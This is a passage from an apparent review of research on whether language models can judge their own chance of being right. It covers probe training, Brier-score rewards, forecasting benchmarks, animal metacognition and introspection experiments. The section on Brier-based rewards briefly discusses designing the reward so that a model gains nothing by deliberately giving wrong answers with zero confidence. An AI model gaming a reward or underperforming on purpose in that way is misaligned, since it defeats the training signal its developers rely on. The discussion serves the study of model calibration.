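Here *H* is the entropy of the probabilities and *M* is the number of options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The entropy is about 0.24 bits and log₂ 4 is 2, so the consistency is 1 − 0.24/2 = 0.88. The accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong, but the consistency is 0.88 either way.

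Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of answering a question correctly. They then attached a probe to the model's last layer and trained both the probe and a small set of added weights until the probe's output came close to the model's accuracy. The adjusted model could no longer answer questions, so one version of the model was predicting the results of another.

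Across models and sets, the correlation between confidence and accuracy on the test topics was 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence and 0.73 for the trained probe. The improvement appeared in every model and every set, but its size is hard to interpret because the method of obtaining confidence changed along with the training. The untrained models, including chat models, also had to reply to a plain text prompt within five tokens, and a better prompt might have raised their correlation.

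A correlation of 0.73 also hides a consistent kind of mistake. On the medical test questions, the trained version of Qwen3.5-9B was suitably confident where it was reliably right, but it was also highly confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its confidence correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence also never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On four-option arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

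### Distance from the training questions

Yax and colleagues suspected that the arithmetic results were better because the test problems were so similar to the training problems. They therefore tested every trained model on all five sets. The last column below is the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with output consistency, so a positive value means that confidence followed accuracy more closely:

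| Trained on | Tested on | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects and medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All five sets | −0.13 |

The last row rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that accuracy is easier to predict in arithmetic. Models trained on academic or medical questions followed output consistency even when tested on arithmetic, and only models trained on similar arithmetic followed accuracy.

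To look at single questions, the researchers measured how far each test question was from the training questions. A separate language model turned each question and its options into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two lists *a* and *b* is

cosine distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. With lists of only two numbers, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are 0.2 apart. The distance of a test question from the training set is its average distance from the 100 nearest training questions.

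For each question they then calculated

|accuracy − confidence| − |consistency − confidence|.

Subtracting the gap between confidence and consistency from the gap between confidence and accuracy gives a positive value when confidence is closer to consistency. For example, if a model favours a wrong option with an accuracy of 0.01, a consistency of 0.88 and a confidence of 0.80, the value is 0.79 − 0.08 = 0.71. Across 38,581 test questions, each measured against all five training sets, this value rose with distance from the training questions, with a correlation of 0.49. Confidence matched accuracy better near the training questions but matched consistency better far from them, where the models therefore did not detect errors that they made consistently.

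The correlation of 0.49 means that distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Some of this may come from differences between the sets, since arithmetic problems are both close together and unlike everything else. The distances also depend on a single embedding model. Even so, the cross-dataset test and the single-question analysis agree, and together they are fairly strong evidence that the trained models used two different signals.

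### First-person and third-person knowledge

Yax and colleagues describe a model tracking the consistency of its outputs as first-person metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own internal state. That state exists for any question, which would explain why the signal carries over to new subjects and appears early in training. They compare tracking the model's accuracy to third-person metacognition, because it learns how well it does on each topic from its results on many questions, much as an outside observer could. This knowledge appears later in training and applies mainly to questions similar to those it was learned from.

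The researchers checked whether the first-person signal was only a copy of the option probabilities, which the model calculates at its last layer. When they moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked output consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy. The model therefore has information about how consistent its answers will be well before it produces one. This result doesn't settle whether reading that information counts as self-monitoring.

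Yax and colleagues argue that, on unfamiliar questions, a model may have no better signal than consistency. It learned from text that contains errors, so it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and there may be no internal difference between the two. This argument is strongest for facts. On a # puzzle, a model that ignores the brackets could still find its error by working through the problem again, because it has been given the rule. The study doesn't show whether models do this, since they weren't allowed to reason and had to give their confidence before answering. Larger models and open questions might also give different results.

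The unfamiliar questions in this study may not have been novel. They were very different from the questions used to train confidence, but the academic and medical sets are public and may have been in the models' original training data. The study shows how well trained confidence carries over to new subjects, but problems of an entirely new type would be a stronger test.

### Fine-tuned confidence in new subjects and formats

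Steyvers and colleagues deliberately used output consistency in some of their training. They asked GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B each question several times and measured the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that accuracy as its confidence. For example, if answers with 90% agreement were right 60% of the time, the model learned to state about 0.6.

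GPT-4.1 mini's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones came from agreement, and using marked answers to convert agreement to accuracy corrected its overconfidence. When the researchers skipped the conversion and trained the model to report agreement itself, its AUROC was about the same, but its expected calibration error (ECE) on academic questions was 0.31 instead of 0.05.

The correction is only valid where consistent answers are right about as often as they were in training, and this may be why calibration carried over less well than discrimination. GPT-4.1 mini trained on academic questions, grade-school mathematics and trivia. On new questions from those three sources, training on each one raised its AUROC by 0.17 on average and lowered its ECE by 0.57. In three new subjects, AUROC rose by 0.05 and ECE fell by only 0.03:

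| New subject | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC, two tasks | ECE before | ECE after | ECE, two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Calibration got worse on the misconceptions, where a model is especially likely to give the same wrong answer every time. This fits the finding by Yax and colleagues, but expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether the model became overconfident or underconfident.

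The columns for two tasks refer to a model that also learned to compare questions. It saw two questions and had to choose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. A model that can rate each question accurately should be able to do this by comparing its ratings. But training on either task didn't improve performance on the other. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines and did not draw on a single underlying sense of certainty.

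Training on both tasks together improved both models' ratings in the new subjects. It also improved GPT-4.1 mini's comparisons but made Llama 3.1 70B's slightly worse. The rate at which Llama chose the question with more consistent answers fell from 0.69 to 0.66. Two models are too few to explain the difference. The failure to transfer between tasks matters more for a calibration test, because it means good ratings may depend on the format in which the model learned to give them.

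### Rewards based on the Brier score

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and a program rewards its better attempts. The usual reward for reasoning is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a careful solution. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and subtracted the squared difference between confidence and result:

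reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average reward is

*p* − [(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is smallest when the model states its true chance of success, and the first rises with that chance. This removes the incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which scores 0, while an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success scores 0.25 on average.

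Some other proper scores would not work in place of the squared difference. The logarithmic penalty, for example, is −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. With that penalty, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is lower than the score for the deliberately wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on six other sets, including trivia, science and mathematics. The separate classifier in the table is a second model that they trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right:

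| Method | AUROC, same set | ECE, same set | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets | Brier score, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Brier-based reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the Brier-based reward distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost as well on other datasets as on its training set, but its ECE was seven times higher on the other datasets. According to the paper, calibration error outside the training set often remains high, and the model may give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

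The results were weaker when the researchers trained the model on mathematics. On other subjects, its AUROC was 0.60 and its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving a confidence of 0.5. A version first trained on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty had a better Brier score, 0.24, but its accuracy on those subjects fell to 43.8%, versus 52.5% with ordinary training.

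Most of the improvement came from the reward. In the first experiment, the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Without that analysis, its ECE on the other sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. A model trained only for right answers had an ECE of 0.39 even when the prompt asked for the same analysis. Another reader could also use the written analysis, so some of the model's discrimination may come from ordinary checking of the text.

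Later papers change how the reward works or what it applies to. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging the reward over every level of risk for a model that must decide whether to answer or abstain. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that with this method, a model can learn only from confidence values it already tries. If it states a confidence of 0.95 on every attempt at a problem, the rewards differ only by whether the answer is right, so the model gets no evidence that 0.6 would have been better. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trains a separate readout of the model's confidence instead of using stated numbers.

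Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, report good results across ten tasks after training on a single set of questions. They mainly wanted a model's stated confidence to match the consistency of its answers, whether or not those answers were right. By that standard, a model that always gives the same wrong answer should state high confidence. The results across tasks fit the finding that consistency is the signal that carries over, but they don't show that the models can detect consistent errors.

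### Testing a model that trained on the score

Good calibration is weaker evidence of self-monitoring in a model that was trained on its calibration score, because the training gives it information about its past results. After being rewarded for accurate confidence on thousands of # puzzles, the model may have learned that it solves 90% of those with two brackets and 30% of those with six. It could then be perfectly calibrated on new # puzzles using those success rates alone.

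The tester needs a type of problem in which the surface features the model learned to use no longer predict difficulty. Inventing another rule would not be enough if bracket counts still predicted success. For a model with a lot of practice on nested arithmetic, suitable problems could be small grid games or an invented grammar. The level-only AUROC remains a useful comparison.

The format should be new as well, because a model can learn habits that suit only one way of asking. For example, the 25% minimum in the medical test is sensible with four options, but it would be far too high for an open question that the model has almost no chance of answering. A tester could replace a rating from 0 to 20 with a choice between two puzzles, or with a bet on the answer.

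Good results in a new format are easier to interpret than bad ones. If confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones on a new type of problem and in a new format, a learned record is a much less likely explanation. If it doesn't, the model may have no self-monitoring, or it may have a signal that it hasn't learned to express in that format. Steyvers and colleagues' results make the second explanation plausible. A tester with access to the model from before its confidence training should test both versions, since good discrimination in the earlier one can't come from that training.

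### Forecasts of events that have not happened

Questions about the future give the strongest guarantee that a model hasn't seen the answers. ForecastBench is an ongoing test of such questions, so Epoch AI considers it free of contamination risk. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and a program generates others from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices.

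The guarantee is weaker if testers use past events to avoid waiting. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives each question a past date and allows the model to use only information published before that date. One question, dated 1 July 2026, is whether growth in the British economy will exceed 0.6% in the first estimate for the second quarter, which appeared on 13 August. The test is fair only if the model's training text also ends before the outcome and its search tool returns no later news.

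Models have improved quickly at forecasting. *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects early ForecastBench results, and Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives later ones. The institute runs ForecastBench, and superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. The later scores are adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the early ones:

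| Forecaster | Scores | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Early | 0.096 |
| General public | Early | 0.121 |
| Best model, shown the crowd's forecast | Early | 0.122 |
| Best model, without the crowd's forecast | Early | 0.136 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released October 2024 | Adjusted | 0.117 |
| Grok 4.20 Preview, October 2025 | Adjusted | 0.102 |
| Superforecasters | Adjusted | about 0.085 |

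The last figure follows from the 0.017 lead that the institute reported for superforecasters over the best models at the time. By July 2026, that lead had nearly gone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for the difference between superforecasters and Cassi AI's system, and values of 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI. The data are compatible with equal accuracy but do not show that accuracy is equal. The institute says the results fit parity better than a lead for AI.

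Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares improving AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in a single round in 2024. The AI systems and superforecasters answered different questions, so the result depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where fast access to data may matter more than judgement.

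Competitions in which humans and AI systems forecast the same questions avoid the problem of an old baseline. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concludes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

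Models have also had trouble forecasting in an unfamiliar format. According to the same article, they did significantly worse on conditional questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. These questions are about how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts quoted in the article expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

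In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227 on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which resolved after the tested models' training cutoffs. This is more than twice Grok's ForecastBench score, but the Kalshi questions may have been harder to predict. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) allows for differences in difficulty by comparing each model with a constant forecast at the base rate.

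### Confidence in an event and confidence in an answer

A forecast is the probability of an event in the world, whereas self-monitoring concerns the model's own success. Two models that forecast the same election face the same result, but if they attempt the same puzzle, one may solve it and the other fail, so the right confidence differs between them. A forecaster that knew its own abilities perfectly would still give heads a probability of 0.5 on a fair coin toss.

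A model can also forecast well from outside information by looking up how often similar events have happened, reading the news or copying the market price. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen calls this kind of research AI's main advantage. He says an AI system can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical frequencies and do a week of his research in half an hour. Another program with the same information could reach the same probability without knowing anything about the first model.

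Calibration on unfamiliar problems may still involve some self-monitoring. A forecaster should move closer to the historical frequency when its research is limited, and the same writer says that AI systems are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. Poor calibration can therefore show that a model doesn't allow for its own ignorance. Good calibration is harder to interpret, because cautious use of historical frequencies would also produce it.

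Asking a model whether its forecast will beat the market doesn't solve the problem, because the model can answer from that forecast alone. Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and the market gives it 0.5. The model gets the better Brier score if the event happens and the worse one if it doesn't, so by its own estimate, its chance of beating the market is also 0.6.

Forecasting questions are also new only in their answers. A model has read about thousands of elections and interest-rate decisions, so most such questions are of a familiar type. A puzzle that a program generates from newly invented rules can be new in type as well. Its answer doesn't exist until the program calculates it, so we can be almost as sure that the model hasn't seen the answer as we can with an unresolved event. Whether the model gets the puzzle right also depends on its own work.

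## Whether pattern-matching can explain good calibration

If a model does well on a test with newly invented puzzles, the argument that it monitors itself has five premises:

1. The puzzles were new, so the model could not recall their answers.
2. The model's confidence was generally higher when it was right than when it was wrong.
3. The match was too close to be due to chance, so the ratings contained information about the model's success.
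4. Since this information did not come from remembered answers, it came from the model's own state.
5. A model that bases its confidence on its own state is monitoring itself.

A careful test can establish the first three claims. The fourth leaves out cues in the question, since a model could lower its confidence whenever it sees many brackets, without registering anything about its own attempt. The fifth depends on what counts as monitoring, because a model could also reach a good confidence rating by solving the puzzle and checking the result, or from how strongly it favours one answer over the others.

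### The precedent in animal research

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about animals, which can't say how confident they are. In Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*, the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming describes how the psychologist David Smith trained a dolphin, Natua, to choose one lever after a high sound and another after a low one. Natua got a fish for each right choice. A third lever gave him an easier trial, and he learned to use it only when the sounds were hard to tell apart. He was also more likely to use it after wavering between the other two. Smith concluded that Natua recognised when he didn't know the answer.

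Learned association offers a simpler explanation. Suppose that after a sound near the boundary, the first two levers have earned an animal a fish half the time, while the third has nearly always earned one. If the animal repeats whatever has earned the most fish after each sound, it will choose the third lever from what it has learned about the sound, without knowing anything about itself. Using formal models, Smith, Beran and colleagues confirmed that rewarding animals directly for "uncertain" responses makes such explanations more plausible. Their models also supported the concern that animals avoid difficult stimuli because those stimuli have brought them errors and few rewards.

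Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, addressed the objection by changing the task after their rhesus macaques had learned to judge their confidence in their answers. In the new task, which tested memory, a monkey saw a series of pictures and then had to pick the one it had seen from a set of nine. Before finding out whether it was right, it chose between two bets for tokens it could exchange for food. The risky bet won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong. The safe bet always won one token. If the monkey has a probability *p* of being right, the risky bet is worth 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3 tokens on average, so it is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds.

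The monkeys chose the risky bet more often when they were right. Kornell and colleagues report that this pattern carried over immediately to a new perceptual task and to a working-memory task. Associations between particular stimuli and bets can't explain the transfer, because the monkeys had no time to learn which new stimuli led to losses. The monkeys also learned to ask for hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error.

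But transfer doesn't rule out an association with something the old and new tasks share. For example, a monkey could learn to bet cautiously after any slow answer, whatever the task. In a later experiment, researchers withheld feedback after each trial, and monkeys still avoided the hardest trials. Le Pelley (2012) argued in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* that simple reinforcement learning explains this too.

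The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex impaired monkeys' confidence judgements but not their accuracy on the perceptual task. In one experiment, the monkeys used their reaction time as a cue only when the researchers had disrupted this area. This counts against the idea that they had been judging by their own hesitation all along, and it suggests that confidence depends on something separate from the process that produces the answer.

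Transfer is weaker evidence of self-monitoring in a language model than in a monkey. Kornell and colleagues knew which tasks their monkeys had practised, whereas a language model's training text covers nearly every kind of task people write about. The model can learn general rules from this text, such as that long questions with unusual terms and several conditions tend to be hard, and such a rule would apply immediately to a newly invented puzzle.

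### Calibration as a test for an indicator of consciousness

The forum post on testing for an indicator of consciousness proposes a calibration test that would change the model instead of the task. The test is meant to show whether language models can tell reliable internal signals from noise, an ability that some theories of consciousness require. On one of these theories, perceptual reality monitoring, a mechanism in the human brain does this sorting, and a mental state becomes conscious when the mechanism classifies it as a reliable representation of the outside world. The author argues that a model would need a similar mechanism to judge its own success by directly accessing its internal states.

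The author concedes that outward cues could explain good calibration. These cues are the question and general knowledge of what language models can do, and a model could also use them to estimate another system's chance of success.

The proposed experiment measures a model's confidence and performance on many tasks, alters the model so that its performance changes, and measures both again. If the altered model's confidence fits its new performance better than the original model's confidence does, the questions can't explain the better fit, because they haven't changed. General knowledge about language models can't explain it either, provided nobody has told the model about the alteration. The pattern of changes has to be intricate because, as one commenter pointed out, a model that has been made bad at everything can become well calibrated by reporting low confidence every time.

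The design directly addresses the fourth premise, but it has a weakness if the alteration consists of extra training, because a model that has just trained on thousands of fraction problems might raise its confidence on anything that resembles them. A positive result would also be limited evidence about consciousness, since it would establish one indicator under one family of theories. The author also acknowledges that the theory concerns perception, while the questions in most calibration studies also draw on memory and reasoning.

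### Reading difficulty from the question

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) looked for any part of a model's confidence that is specific to that model. They tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six existing sets of questions. Before any attempt, they asked each model whether it could answer each question, and allowed only yes or no. One set, SQuAD, contains questions about Wikipedia passages. Moran and Whiting removed the passages, so the model had to judge whether it could answer from memory.

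Yes/no judgements can hide agreement between models. Suppose one model answers yes to 80 of 100 questions and another answers yes to only 40, all of them among the first model's 80. The ordinary correlation between their judgements is 0.41. But the two models may rank the questions identically and differ only in how easy a question must be for them to answer yes. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which would be 1 in this example. It assumes that each judgement depends on whether a continuous estimate falls above or below the model's cut-off, and measures how closely the two models' estimates agree.

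On SQuAD, a single scale shared by all the models accounted for about 55% of the variation in these estimates. The models mostly agreed about which questions were hard but differed in their cut-offs. A shared scale was also dominant, though less so, on the academic questions of MMLU-Pro and the legal questions of LegalBench. It did not appear on the mathematics and programming sets, but the method's assumptions did not hold there, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

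They then tested whether the shared confidence scale matched a shared scale of actual difficulty. Across all SQuAD questions, the correlation was 0.59. It fell to 0.23 on contested questions, which they defined as those that between 10% and 90% of the models answered correctly and between 10% and 90% expected to answer. On most sets they also asked models that had answered correctly with full information whether they could have done so without it:

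| Question set | Before attempt, all | Before attempt, contested | After success, all | After success, contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| LegalBench | 0.04 | −0.03 | not asked | not asked |
| MATH | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| SciCode | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Moran and Whiting describe the relationship as collapsing on every set, but on MATH the correlation after success barely changed. Part of the fall on the other sets is mechanical, because removing the easiest and hardest questions lowers almost any correlation. If the removal had narrowed only one of the two scales, it would have had to cut the spread of scores to about a third to explain the whole drop on SQuAD. It narrowed both, so a smaller cut in each could have been enough. The result still shows that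 the shared estimate is a poor guide to the questions on which models differ, which are where self-knowledge would be most useful.

### Comparing two models question by question

A second analysis by Moran and Whiting bears more directly on self-monitoring. For each pair of models and each question, they subtracted one model's judgement from the other's (yes is 1, no is 0) and did the same with the results. If each model knows its own abilities, the one that says yes should be right more often on the questions where they disagree. Any difficulty that both models notice cancels out in the subtraction. Four questions are enough to show the calculation:

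| Question | Confidence, A minus B | Result, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 |

The measure is a rank correlation, Kendall's τ-b:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √((*N* − *T*<sub>1</sub>)(*N* − *T*<sub>2</sub>))

*N* is the number of pairs of questions, here six. *C* is the number of pairs in which both columns change in the same direction, and *D* is the number in which they change in opposite directions. *T*<sub>1</sub> and *T*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of ties in the first and second columns. Here *C* is 3, *D* is 0, *T*<sub>1</sub> is 1 and *T*<sub>2</sub> is 2, so τ = 3/√(5 × 4) = 0.67.

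The real averages were far lower, at 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. To find out what individual self-knowledge would have produced, Moran and Whiting kept each model's confidence paired with its results but shuffled the questions separately for each model. This preserved each model's calibration and removed anything the models shared. On SQuAD, the shuffled data gave a much higher τ than the real data, so most of the models' calibration came from a shared sense of difficulty.

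Even the small positive values may not reflect self-knowledge. A model that refuses every question and always answers no will look well calibrated beside any model that succeeds, only because it is less accurate. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every set except MATH.

They also compared three ways of predicting whether a model would be right. The first was the share of 20 repeated judgements in which it said yes. The second was the average judgement of all the models. The third was a simple classifier that used 19 features of the question, such as its length, its reading level and whether it began with "why". The values are AUROCs:

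| Question set | Model | Own confidence | All models' average | Question features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 |
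| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 |

The classifier clearly beats the model's own confidence on LegalBench and roughly equals it on MATH and MMLU-Pro. On SQuAD it is close to chance, so length and wording don't explain GPT-4o's 0.731. GPT-4o's confidence might depend on a subtler feature, such as how obscure the subject is, or on some internal signal of what it remembers.

In six of the seven rows, the average confidence of all the models predicts a model's success better than its own confidence does. This suggests that models lack private knowledge of themselves, but averaging 20 judgements removes a lot of noise, so the average could predict better even if every model had some. The average also includes the model whose success it predicts. A comparison with one other model of similar ability would be fairer.

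These results are good evidence that confidence before an attempt is mostly a judgement about the question. They don't rule out a small component specific to the model, such as the six-point difference that Kadavath and colleagues found in trained models or the modest correlations that survived Ackerman's controls. A yes/no judgement can also hide self-knowledge, because a model would probably answer yes whether its chance of success was 0.6 or 0.95. All six sets are existing benchmarks, so the models may have seen the questions before, and some questions may be unanswerable without the passages that originally came with them. Most importantly, Moran and Whiting did not ask models to rate an answer they had just given, which is the main measure in a test on novel problems.

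### Solving the problem first

MATH was the exception because some models worked out the answer before saying whether they could solve the problem. Moran and Whiting found that the effect came from pairs in which one model had been trained in step-by-step reasoning and the other had not. The median τ in those pairs was 0.129, and pairs of models of the same type showed no significant effect. A program searched the replies for signs of a solution, such as mathematical notation, numbered steps and phrases that announce a result. On many of the questions that produced the effect, the reasoning model had solved the problem first and based its yes or no on how the attempt went.

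Moran and Whiting argue that two reasoning models show no effect because both are computing rather than introspecting. But two models can attempt the same problem and get different results, and each model's confidence should then follow its own attempt. A simpler explanation may be that reasoning models solve most of the MATH problems, which leaves few cases where one succeeds and the other fails.

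Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied the amount of reasoning directly. They gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and had it state a confidence after each answer. When the model was about to stop reasoning too early, their program added "Wait" to make it continue. With no reasoning, the AUROC of its confidence was 0.56, close to chance. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, it reached about 0.80. On factual questions, longer reasoning made the confidence more informative without improving accuracy, so the gain there did not come from better answers.

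Podolak and Verma describe two possible sources of a model's stated confidence. The model might read it from a hidden internal state, or it might have to write out several possible answers and then summarise how much they varied. To choose between these explanations, they gave DeepSeek's reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o mini, which estimated how likely DeepSeek was to give each final answer. If the reasoning about Charles Babbage's birthplace wavered between two cities, for example, GPT-4o mini might give Cambridge 90% and London 10%. They measured GPT-4o mini's uncertainty by the entropy of its estimate, which is 0.47 bits in this example.

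After about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC was 0.841 for the reader's measure and 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that the reasoning contains almost all of the confidence signal and that the model has no hidden state to draw on.

The first conclusion goes too far. The rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.57, so they often disagreed about particular questions even though they were equally useful overall. The reader's task was also easier than it seems, because the prompt told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned. The published example includes the sentence "My confidence is high". A reader that finds such a sentence is repeating the model's self-assessment, so its success doesn't show that the model could do without one.

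The results do not rule out a hidden state either. On factual questions, confidence without any reasoning had an AUROC of 0.66, well above chance. The study also tested only one model, which had learned to reason before answering and probably performs unusually badly when a program stops it from doing so.

Researchers disagree about whether solving a problem before predicting success counts as self-monitoring. Moran and Whiting exclude it by definition, because they want to know whether a model can assess an ability without using it. In their view, a model that solves the problem and then reports success has only done the task. They note that Yoon and colleagues treat the same behaviour as a real strength of reasoning models. Nelson and Narens's account supports this broader view, since they count keeping track of a task in progress as monitoring. For example, a student who checks an answer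 and finds a mistake has learned something about how well they did.

The broader view is enough for a user who wants to know which answers to check. But it only weakly supports the fifth premise when another reader of the same working could give the same rating.

### Consistent answers and firm errors

Output consistency is a more clearly internal source of confidence. When Podolak and Verma had DeepSeek answer each question ten times without reasoning, the spread of its answers had an AUROC of 0.88, while its stated confidence, also without reasoning, had an AUROC of only 0.56. The model's tendency to vary its answer therefore held a lot of information that its stated confidence missed. A model that could detect this tendency would have a useful signal on a new puzzle that nobody could get from the question alone.

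A model can be perfectly calibrated even if it relies on this signal alone and so misses the errors it makes every time. Suppose it attempts 100 # puzzles. It always solves 60 of them and always gives the same wrong answer to another 10, because it ignores the brackets. On the remaining 30 it wavers between two answers and is right half the time. If it has learned from experience how often consistent answers are right, it will state 0.86 on the first 70 puzzles (60/70) and 0.5 on the other 30. Both numbers match its success rates, so its calibration is perfect, and its AUROC is 0.70. Yet it gives the 10 repeated errors the same confidence as the 60 correct answers.

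Yax and colleagues found this pattern in trained models on unfamiliar questions. A tester can look for it by giving a model each puzzle in several separate sessions, then comparing its confidence on puzzles it always solves with its confidence on those where it always gives the same wrong answer. If the two sets are equally difficult for other models and confidence is clearly lower on the consistent errors, the model must have some information besides the consistency of its answers.

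### First-order and second-order processes

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard. They first require privileged access, which means that a model's report about itself must depend on something in its activations that nobody could work out from the input. In terms of information theory, if *t* is the input, *h* the activations and *y* the property that the model reports, then

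*I*(*t*; *y*) must be low and *I*(*h*; *y*) must be high,

where *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In a calibration test, *y* is the model's success. If the number of brackets predicts success well, *I*(*t*; *y*) is high, and good confidence ratings don't demonstrate privileged access.

Singh and colleagues found that two earlier kinds of experiment didn't separate a model's use of its own activations from its use of the input text. In one, researchers used a model's activations to sort sentences into two groups, gave the model some labelled examples and had it label the rest. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could do about as well using only the representations of the input words before the model had processed them. When they built the groups from random labels, so that a sentence's meaning no longer helped, the models did little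 better than always choosing the more common label. This failure is harder to interpret than the classifier result, because an arbitrary grouping may be difficult to learn from examples even for a model that has access to its activations.

In the other kind of experiment, researchers added the activation pattern for a concept, such as "poetry", while a model was running and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B did better than chance when the only options were an injected thought or nothing. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote into the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. The models often reported an injected thought in these trials as well. Even when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, they could not reliably tell the two apart. They may have detected that something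 was odd without recognising its source.

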